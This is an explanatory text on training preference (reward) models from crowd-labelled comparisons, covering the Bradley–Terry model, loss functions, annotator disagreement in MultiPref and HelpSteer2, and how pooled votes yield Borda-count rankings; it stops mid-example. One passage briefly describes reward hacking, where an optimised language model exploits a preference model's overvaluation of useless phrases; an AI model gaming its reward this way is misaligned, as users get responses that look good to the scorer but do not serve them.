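# Loss functions and label distributions in training preference models from crowd-labelled data

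## How preference models are trained on crowd labels

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and estimates, usually as a single number, how well people would judge the response. Developers train it on the judgements of many annotators, often paid crowd workers, and then use its scores to choose among responses or to train the system that writes them. Training a system on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and because the score serves as the reward, many papers call the preference model a reward model. In the usual process, as described in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), a developer first fits the preference model to the pooled comparisons of many crowd workers and then optimises a language model against its scores.

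Annotators often disagree, but training has to combine their judgements into one model. The labels and the loss function largely determine which features of those judgements the model keeps. The loss function is a formula for the distance between the model's predictions and the labels, which training makes as small as it can. One combination of label and loss may preserve only the majority's choice, another the exact share of votes, and another the whole range of verdicts, including those of the few people who found a response harmful.

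### One prompt, two responses, ten annotators

Suppose a user writes, "I have had a headache for three days. What can I take?" Response A names a common painkiller and gives a dose. Response B names the same painkiller but gives no dose and advises seeing a doctor. Ten annotators read both responses, and the developer records their judgements in three formats.

| Format | What the ten annotators answer |
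|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | A is better: 7; B is better: 3 |
| Graded comparison | A much better: 2; A slightly better: 5; B slightly better: 2; B much better: 1 |
| Response category for A | helpful and harmless: 8; harmless but unhelpful: 1; harmful: 1 |
| Response category for B | helpful and harmless: 7; harmless but unhelpful: 3; harmful: 0 |

The formats record different information about the same ten people. The pairwise vote doesn't show that one of the three who chose B thinks A is dangerous. The graded comparison hints at this, since someone answered "B much better", but a strong preference can also come from disliking A's style. The response categories record the judgment of harm directly, but if an annotator puts both responses into "helpful and harmless", they don't record which one she prefers.

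Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three formats used in practice: five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", an eight-point scale without a tie in some early work on language models, and ratings of single responses from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on comparisons. Lambert points out that a comparison is relative, so the winner may be only the less incorrect of two wrong answers.

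An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each possible label. For response A and the three categories, it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). For a pairwise vote, the distribution can be given as one number, the vote share, which is the fraction of annotators who prefer a given response. The vote share for A is 0.7. A hard label is a single label per item. It can come from a majority vote, which gives "A", or from one annotator, and then it depends on who happened to get the task. A soft label is a training target that keeps the vote share or the label distribution.

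Much of the recorded detail is discarded before training. Lambert and colleagues report that developers often reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response, because such data are easy to optimise. The eight-point answers in the early work were also reduced to this form. Some researchers keep part of the information about preference strength. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a variant that multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two responses are on a scale of good, normal and bad.

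### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links the scores of two responses to the chance that a person prefers one of them. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin, r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the margin is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69; a margin of 2 gives 0.88. The formula uses only the margin, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. A score of 1.2 alone therefore does not mean that a response is acceptable, and two harmful responses can have any scores whose margin fits the votes.

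The loss that goes with this model is cross-entropy: minus the log of the predicted probability, averaged over the target labels. With q for the target share of A, the loss on one pair is

loss = −q log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − q) log P(B preferred to A).

For a hard label only one of the two terms remains, and the loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Some papers print this loss with the sign reversed, as log(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected)). Lambert and colleagues do so, as do Lambert and Calandra (2023) in *The Alignment Ceiling*, although both papers explain in the next sentence that the loss should increase the distance between the two responses. The printed formula falls as the rejected response's score rises, so minimising it would train a model to prefer the rejected responses.

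In the headache pair, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the label is A, the majority's choice, and 1.17 if it is B. With the soft label of 0.7, the loss is 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0.61.

The two labels affect the loss differently as the margin grows. At a margin of 2, the loss under the majority label drops from 0.37 to 0.13, and it keeps falling towards zero as long as training pushes the scores apart. Under the soft label, the loss rises from 0.61 to 0.73. It is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, where the predicted probability equals the vote share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that, in general, minimising the logistic loss also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the raters' label distribution and the predicted one, because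 the two quantities differ only by a constant that the model cannot affect.

A developer can get the same result without computing a vote share. If the ten votes enter the data as separate hard labels, seven for A and three for B, their average loss equals the loss under the soft label. Taking the majority vote first discards the three votes for B. These results hold for one pair considered alone. A longer argument is needed to show what the loss recovers when one model must fit many pairs labelled by people who disagree.

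Cross-entropy and the Bradley–Terry model are also separate choices, though papers often present them as one. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) kept the loss but changed the rule for the probability. They replaced the usual rule, which compares the total reward collected in each sequence of actions, with one that compares how far each sequence departs from the best possible decisions. The new rule better predicted the human choices they had collected in a simulated task. So when a preference model fails to capture some feature of the crowd's judgements, the cause may be the labels, the loss or the assumed link between scores and choices.

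### Where the model came from

The link is much older than language models. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two things perceives the value of each with some random error and picks the one that seems higher at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula for tournaments in the 1920s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) shows that both models start from hidden values plus random error and differ only in the distribution of the error. The Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley–Terry formula. In this derivation, the random error is in a single judge's perception, so neither model needs a crowd that disagrees.

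*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula and its cross-entropy loss into modern reinforcement learning. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked which clip they preferred. The database stored each answer as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on the preferred one, or half on each if the annotator found them equally good. It excluded pairs the annotator could not compare. The format could therefore store soft labels, but an equal split meant that one annotator had no preference, not that several annotators disagreed.

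Researchers then applied the method to language models. They first collected choices among four responses and later mainly used pairs, for summaries and then for general chat. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls the Bradley–Terry formulation the default objective for training on pairwise data. Much of its popularity comes from convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on score differences and recommends the model for its simple loss. It also warns that real labels reflect fatigue, expertise, ambiguous tasks and disagreement about values as well. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* objects that preferences have many dimensions and that the method reduces them to one number.

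### Scores, distributions and their uses

Most preference models start as language models. The developer adds a small output layer, in the simplest case a linear layer with one output, which gives each response a single score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes from the model's internal representation at the last token, the last piece of text in the response.

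The other form of output is a distribution, in which the model gives each response a probability for every category or every possible score. Cross-entropy extends directly to this case. If q_k is the share of annotators who chose category k and p_k is the predicted probability, the loss is the sum of −q_k log p_k over the categories. Suppose the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for response A. The loss is 0.68 against the annotators' distribution of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 0.36 against the majority's category alone, in which case the 0.1 predicted for "harmful" counts as misplaced probability. The formula ignores the order of the categories, which is one reason some researchers prefer an optimal-transport loss, based on the cost of moving probability from one category to another.

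A trained preference model's score has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, say sixteen, and the developer's software returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model receives the score as a reward after completing each response, and many small updates make high-scoring responses more likely. Both procedures favour high scores, so they also favour responses that score higher than they deserve. Lambert and Calandra describe this problem in reinforcement learning, where the preference model overvalues phrases that do nothing for the user and the optimiser exploits the error. If the preference model predicts a distribution, the developer must reduce it to a single score before either procedure can use it. The developer can take the mean or subtract a penalty for the predicted chance of harm, but the penalty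 is possible only if the model has learned to predict that chance.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and ignorance

A model's prediction that a person will prefer A with probability 0.7 can reflect quite different situations, all of which people call uncertainty.

A 70/30 split in the labels may reflect disagreement between people, where seven annotators in ten prefer A, three prefer B, and each would answer the same way tomorrow. Such disagreement is common. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one project whose screened annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. More training data will not remove the split, because the labels are not mistakes.

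It may also represent individual inconsistency, where each annotator finds the choice hard and picks A about seven times out of ten. A single round of votes cannot distinguish this from disagreement between annotators, so the developer would have to ask the same people again. Researchers often model inconsistency by multiplying the scores by a number, which Kaufmann and colleagues call a rationality coefficient, before putting them into the formula. With a margin of 0.85, the annotator picks A 70% of the time if the coefficient is 1 and about 93% of the time if it is 3. The votes alone do not determine the coefficient, because larger scores have the same effect. Christiano and colleagues made the cruder assumption that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the margin grows, so one mistake by an annotator cannot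 produce an enormous loss.

A prediction can also be uncertain because the model had too little relevant training data. If the data contained few questions about medicine, a prediction of 0.7 on a medical question may be little more than a guess, and more labels would improve it. Christiano and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by training several models on different random samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions varied. They then sent the pairs with the most variation to the annotators, an approximation they called crude and which made the results worse in some tasks. Variation among models is different from disagreement among people. When a pair divides the crowd evenly, well-trained models may all predict 0.5.

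### Spread and risk

Spread is how much annotators' judgements of the same response differ. Risk is the chance and severity of an unfavourable judgement, such as a minority finding the response harmful. A model can predict the average judgement perfectly without representing spread or risk.

In the headache example, if "helpful and harmless" counts as 2, "harmless but unhelpful" as 1 and "harmful" as 0, responses A and B both have a mean rating of 1.7. Response A received eight, one and one of these verdicts, respectively, and response B received seven, three and none. The variance, a common measure of spread, is 0.41 for A and 0.21 for B. A tenth of the annotators find A harmful, and nobody finds B harmful.

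In this example, the response with higher variance is also riskier, but that is not always the case. A response that half the annotators call helpful and half call unhelpful has a variance of 0.25, while one that nineteen in twenty call helpful and one in twenty calls harmful has a variance of 0.19. A developer who avoided high variance would reject the first response, which nobody called harmful, and keep the second. Averages can also mislead, because the categories have no inherent numerical values. If "harmful" counts as −10 instead of 0, the mean for A falls to 0.7 while the mean for B stays at 1.7.

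A preference model trained on the pairwise votes uses none of this information. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the seven votes for A and three for B scores A about 0.85 higher than B, so best-of-two selection returns A. The judgement that A is harmful affects that margin only as one of the three votes for B, with the same weight as a vote based on a mild preference for B's wording.

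## What repeated annotation shows about disagreement

The headache example has ten judgements, but few real items have that many. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one randomly chosen judgement per pair to imitate ordinary data collection, although its dataset offers four. With a single judgement per item, nobody can tell which items divide people. Much of the evidence on disagreement therefore comes from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their creators at first published only merged labels, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgements in *Diverging Preferences*.

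### The datasets and their merged labels

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, four people chose the better response or a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. Two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two were ordinary crowd workers. All came from a pool of 227 people. The official label is the majority vote.

In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so researchers who want to compare two responses have to subtract one rating from the other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for publishing every annotator's labels, notes that HelpSteer2's creators first released only the mean scores. They also left out the samples with high disagreement. The first release had about 10,000 samples, and Zhang and colleagues put the contested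 ones back, which gave them 12,000 pairs.

Newer datasets also go through such filters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. For each pair, the creators kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five people judge a pair, and three find A slightly better while two find B much better. The filter keeps the three votes for A, and the pair enters the dataset as unanimous. It would also remove the judgement of a single annotator in five who saw a danger in A.

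Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, list these three datasets and a fourth, PersonalLLM, as recent sources with several judgements per pair, and report that a substantial fraction of the pairs have split votes. But in one of the four datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the votes came from several existing preference models, so a split there is not evidence that people disagree. Datasets with large groups of human annotators are rare. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 annotators rated harm on a scale from 0 to 100, but they rated users' prompts, not AI responses.

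### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, they count a difference of one point between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and two or more as significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. These include the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs in which each response has at least one annotator who significantly prefers it. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

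Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, converted MultiPref's answers into numbers from −2 to 2 and found judgements on opposite sides of zero in 45.64% of pairs. This count includes pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, which probably explains most of the difference from 39%. They class 11.40% of the pairs as polarised, close to the 11% in which Zhang and colleagues found significant preferences on both sides.

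The HelpSteer2 figures describe single responses. Helpfulness ratings, here numbered 0 to 4, differed by at least two points for 43.49% of responses, and 24.34% of responses had both low and high ratings. The second figure depends heavily on the cutoffs for "low" and "high". It is close to the 24% of pairs that diverge, but the two are different quantities. Suppose a strict annotator rates two responses 2 and 1, and a lenient one rates them 4 and 3. The ratings for each response are two points apart, yet both annotators prefer the first response. Some of the spread in ratings therefore reflects how people use the scale, and comparing responses removes that part.

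Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators often form separate camps, especially on subjective qualities. However, HelpSteer2 annotators disagreed about correctness and helpfulness to almost the same extent. For correctness, 41.99% of the ratings were at least two points apart, and 24.24% of items had both low and high ratings. Taste should matter less when judging whether an answer is right, so mistakes or differences in strictness probably explain part of the disagreement.

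Annotators seem to agree much more often about harmlessness, with unanimous annotations for 87.11% of MultiPref's pairs. But each annotation compares two responses, and four ties count as unanimous, so annotators can agree that two responses are equally harmless or equally harmful. The figure is therefore little evidence of how often people disagree about whether a single response is harmful.

### What three to five annotators can measure

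If 10% of people would call a response harmful, the chance that none of three randomly chosen annotators will is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The table gives this chance for other group sizes, and two calculations for a pair of responses that splits people 70 to 30. The typical error is the standard deviation of the measured vote share.

| Annotators | Nobody reports a harm that 10% of people see | A 70/30 pair looks unanimous | Typical error in a 70% vote share |
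|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 37% | 26 points |
| 4 | 66% | 25% | 23 points |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 20 points |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 14 points |
| 30 | 4% | under 0.1% | 8 points |

With three annotators, the measured share who see a harm can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If a tenth of people see the harm, the measured share is therefore either zero or at least three times too high. A majority of the three annotators would report the harm less than 3% of the time.

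Small groups also make opinion look more uniform than it is. The variance of n ratings around their own mean is, on average, (n − 1)/n of the population variance, or two thirds for three annotators and four fifths for five. If the population variance matched the 0.41 found among the ten verdicts on response A in the headache example, groups of three would have an average variance of 0.27.

For the same reason, the rate of disagreement depends on how many annotators label each pair. If the public divides nine to one on a pair, three annotators will disagree 27% of the time, four will disagree 34% of the time, and five 41%. MultiPref's 45.64% would therefore be higher with more annotators. Its rate of unanimity on harmlessness is just as sensitive to the number of annotators. If three pairs in eight divided people nine to one, and everyone agreed on the rest, four annotators would still be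 unanimous on 87% of the pairs.

These calculations assume that annotators are drawn independently and at random from the relevant public, but crowd workers and graduates are not. Hiring more of them would reduce the random error without making the annotators more representative.

A model can still learn from small groups of annotators, because the errors average out over many similar items. If three annotators judge each of 1,000 responses that a tenth of people would call harmful, about 300 of the 3,000 judgements will be "harmful". Checking the model's prediction for a single response is harder. If 10% of people would call the response harmful, three annotators will usually give no harmful verdicts, so a correct prediction will look too high.

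### Why annotators disagree

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. These fall into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style (verbosity, format, complexity and taste), refusals (the four rows from safety to the choice between two refusals) and errors. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

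| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
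| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat for a newcomer: more or less technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physical discipline of pets: a rejection of the idea or a list of ways | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: a refusal to evaluate it or a guess at its meaning | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A loaded question about Latinos: two ways to reject the premise | 20% | 0% |
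| Errors | A number-theory algorithm: one answer wrongly turns to prime sieves | 14% | 24% |

The choice of prompts affects these figures. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmlessness, while HelpSteer2 has no safety disagreements in the sample. HelpSteer2 would therefore give a preference model few of the severe minority judgments that matter for risk, even if the developer kept every annotator's vote.

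Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, since factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the cases. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and a visible difference in length may not be why annotators chose as they did. Showing that length causes disagreement would also require knowing how often the responses differ in length in pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers sometimes disagreed with each other about the causes. When three of them independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same causes was 0.59 and 0.58.

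### How existing models score divided pairs

Whatever causes disagreement, a useful preference model should give a smaller margin to pairs people disagree on than to pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct do this. They trained one version on majority labels and another on each annotator's judgement as a separate example, then scored 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

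On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels assigned its higher-scored response an average win probability of 0.79. The average was 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged received probabilities close to those of the agreed pairs. A model that predicted HelpSteer2's merged ratings directly showed the same pattern less strongly. The average gap between its ratings of the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides and 0.86 on ties.

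The researchers also tested how well a small margin identified pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The majority-label models reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger published models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion, reached 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. A small margin therefore did not indicate division, and for some models the divided pairs tended to have slightly larger margins. This may be because the responses in strongly divided pairs often differ conspicuously, as when one is a refusal and the other a full answer, and models have learned to score such responses far apart.

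Merging the labels cannot fully explain why the margin fails to track disagreement. The models trained on every judgement had smaller margins overall, with an average probability of 0.67 on MultiPref's agreed pairs, but their AUROC was no better, at 0.438 and 0.489. For any single pair, separate votes have the same effect on the loss as the vote share, but at least in these experiments, training on them did not make the margin track disagreement on new pairs. A mean-variance model that Zhang and colleagues propose was better at detecting disagreement.

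Language models used as judges have a similar weakness, in that they often pick a winner even when annotators disagree. With a widely used prompt, a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of those on which they disagreed most. When annotators split over a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Developers who check a preference model against such a judge will therefore often see a clear winner where people disagreed.

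### Error, ambiguity or values

*RE-PO* (2025) interprets disagreement in the same MultiPref votes differently, attributing it to differences in annotators' reliability. It estimates how reliable each of the 227 annotators is and uses the estimates while training a language model directly on the comparisons. With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model picks the winners, rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. This gain doesn't show that the less "reliable" annotators were mistaken, because a minority with unusual but consistent tastes would also get low reliability estimates from a method that scores annotators by their agreement with others.

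Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, judged 300 pairs and agreed almost 80% of the time. Their agreement may reflect easy pairs, careful judging or similar tastes.

Asking the same person twice can separate some of these possibilities. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. When one person had rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. PluriHarms annotators did not rate identical prompts, so the researchers compared each person's scores for similar ones. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, three of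 which had the same meaning in different words. On those three pairs, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator judged identical content inconsistently. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled attitude. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions do not show that most annotations lack a real preference. They do weaken the inference that a split vote reflects different values, since annotators who are inconsistent in their own judgements can also disagree with each other by accident.

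Removing inconsistent annotators could change what a preference model learns about harm. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary when she rates the same prompt again. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a preference model.

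Repeated annotation also cannot reveal ambiguity in the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answers next month, so their disagreement would look like a difference of values, although clearer instructions might remove it. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups use the same question differently.

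## What losses on pairwise votes can recover

With three to five annotators per pair, chance alone distorts the vote share. To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose an unlimited number of people compare responses A and B, a share p of them prefers A, and the preference model can give the pair any margin m = r(A) − r(B). The margin it learns then depends only on p and the loss.

### The best margin under each loss

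Most pairwise losses apply one function, ℓ, to the lead of the response that the annotator chose. A vote for A costs ℓ(m) and a vote for B costs ℓ(−m), so the average loss over the crowd is

L(m) = p ℓ(m) + (1 − p) ℓ(−m).

Logistic cross-entropy uses ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)). The slope of L(m) is then σ(m) − p, where σ is the logistic function, σ(m) is the predicted probability and p is the vote share. The slope is negative when the predicted probability is below the vote share and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal, at m = log(p/(1 − p)). A 60% majority gives a margin of 0.405 and a 90% majority gives 2.197. A developer can also calculate the vote share from this margin, using p = σ(m).

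The hinge loss, ℓ(m) = max(0, 1 − m), is zero once the chosen response leads by at least 1. If a fraction p of people prefer A and A leads B by m, the average loss for m between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)m, which falls as m rises when A has the majority. Past 1, the votes for A add no loss but the loss from votes for B keeps growing, so the average rises again. The average loss is therefore lowest at a margin of exactly 1, whether A has 51% of the votes or 99%.

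A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. Replacing ℓ(−m) with K − ℓ(m) gives

L(m) = (1 − p)K + (2p − 1) ℓ(m).

If A has a majority, 2p − 1 is positive, so the average is lowest at the margin where ℓ is lowest, regardless of the size of the majority. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)), has no minimum, so training pushes the margin up indefinitely.

Squared error on the margin, (1 − m)², gives a best margin of 2p − 1. Squared error on the predicted probability s = σ(m) is (1 − s)², known as the Brier score, and has the same optimum as cross-entropy. The Brier score is the square of the sigmoid loss, 1 − s. The sigmoid loss discards the vote share because its average, p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, is a straight line in s, with its lowest point at one end. Squaring the loss recovers the share because the average becomes a parabola whose lowest point is at s = p.

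| Loss | ℓ(m) | Best margin if p is above one half | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 | Margin reveals p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic cross-entropy | log(1 + exp(−m)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.405 | 2.197 | Yes |
| Squared error on the probability | (1 − σ(m))² | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.405 | 2.197 | Yes |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | half of log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.203 | 1.099 | Yes |
| Squared error on the margin | (1 − m)² | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
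| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ramp (symmetric) | (1 − m)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | any value from 1 up | 1 or more | 1 or more | No |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | no finite value | unlimited | unlimited | No |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 1 − m | no finite value | unlimited | unlimited | No |

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such losses by two properties from classification theory. A loss is classification-calibrated if its best margin always favours the majority's choice, as is true of every loss in the table. A loss allows class probability estimation if the vote share can also be recovered from its best margin, which is not possible with any symmetric loss.

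The table assumes that nothing else limits the scores. If a developer penalizes the squared scores, the unhinged loss has a finite optimum with a margin proportional to 2p − 1, so the developer can recover the vote share from the margin.

### Why votes and their average give the same result

Let z be the label, with 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The two possible costs under cross-entropy, log(1 + exp(m)) and log(1 + exp(−m)), differ by exactly m, so the loss can be written as

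loss(z, m) = log(1 + exp(m)) − z m.

The label appears only in the last term, multiplied by the margin. In mathematical terms, the loss is affine in z. If E[z] is the average label, the average loss is therefore

E[loss(z, m)] = log(1 + exp(m)) − E[z] m = loss(E[z], m).

Training on individual votes has the same expected loss at every margin as training on their average, so both have the same optimum. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) call this property feedback affinity and prove it for cross-entropy and for a version of the hinge loss that accepts soft labels. They also show that two labelling schemes with the same average label for every pair give any model the same expected loss.

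Crowds with very different opinions can produce the same average label. If a tie counts as 0.5, the average is 0.8 both when 60 people in 100 prefer A and 40 call the pair a tie, and when 80 prefer A and 20 prefer B. Cross-entropy therefore gives both pairs the same best margin, 1.386. Similarly, the best margin is zero both when everyone calls the pair a tie and when half the crowd strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. Disagreement affects only the size of the margin, which can also be small for other reasons.

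Even this signal requires enough votes on the pair or on similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models, including those trained on every individual judgement, did not give smaller margins to new pairs on which annotators were divided.

With limited data, votes and averages are no longer equivalent, because an average is less noisy than a single vote. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the training problem's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter upper bound on the error on unseen data, but a tighter bound does not establish that the resulting model is better.

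Their proof assumes that the mean label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. They compare this to Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But people who guess a weight are all estimating the same number, whereas an annotator who answers "slightly better" is usually describing her own preference. In the headache example, if the four grades count as 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the ten answers average 0.625, although 70% of the annotators prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would make the numbers comparable, but the annotators would be forecasting other people's opinions.

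### The lowest loss a model can reach

A model that predicts the vote share perfectly still has a positive cross-entropy loss whenever people disagree. At the best margin, the loss equals the entropy of the labels,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The minimum average cross-entropy loss on a pair's votes is zero when the votes are unanimous, 0.325 for a 90/10 split, 0.611 for 70/30 and 0.673 for 60/40. It is highest for an even split, at log 2, or 0.693. Better training can reduce only the loss above this minimum.

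Ties can create a floor on the loss even when annotators don't disagree. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a preference model with cross-entropy on pairs of clips from Atari games. Like Christiano and colleagues, they stored a tie as half a vote for each clip. By the formula above, each tie adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, even though only one annotator judged the pair. If a fifth of the labels were ties and the model predicted all the others perfectly, the average loss could not fall below 0.139.

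A loss is hard to interpret without knowing how divided the labels are. An average loss of 0.68 would be excellent if every pair split people 60 to 40, but poor if most pairs were unanimous. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on any label, so a loss near that value can come from a model that perfectly predicts an evenly divided crowd or from one that has learned nothing.

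The floor applies to votes the model has not seen. With one vote per training pair, a flexible model can memorise the votes and bring its training loss close to zero, below the entropy of the crowd's opinion. Its margins are then too large. Majority labels remove the floor because they leave no sign of disagreement in the training data.

Developers can also lose the vote share after training. Ibarz and colleagues regarded the scale of the learned scores as arbitrary. Every 100,000 steps they rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, because their reinforcement learning algorithm was sensitive to the size of the reward. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores and the ratios between margins, but the logistic function of a rescaled margin no longer gives the vote share.

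### Many responses and the Borda count

A preference model gives each response one score, which it uses in every comparison involving that response, so it cannot fit each pair's margin separately. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one set of scores can match every vote share. But when voters have different preferences, often no set of scores can match all the vote shares.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences annotators' judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, training with cross-entropy on pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each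 candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The proof uses the slope of the loss, which for one pair was σ(m) − p. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the slope with respect to one response's score is proportional to the sum of these differences over all the other responses. This sum is zero at the optimum, so the response's predicted vote shares must have the same total as its actual vote shares. A response with a higher total therefore gets a higher score, but its individual predicted shares do not have to match the actual ones.

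An example from the paper has three responses, here called X, Y and Z, whose value differs between groups of people.

| Share of people | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

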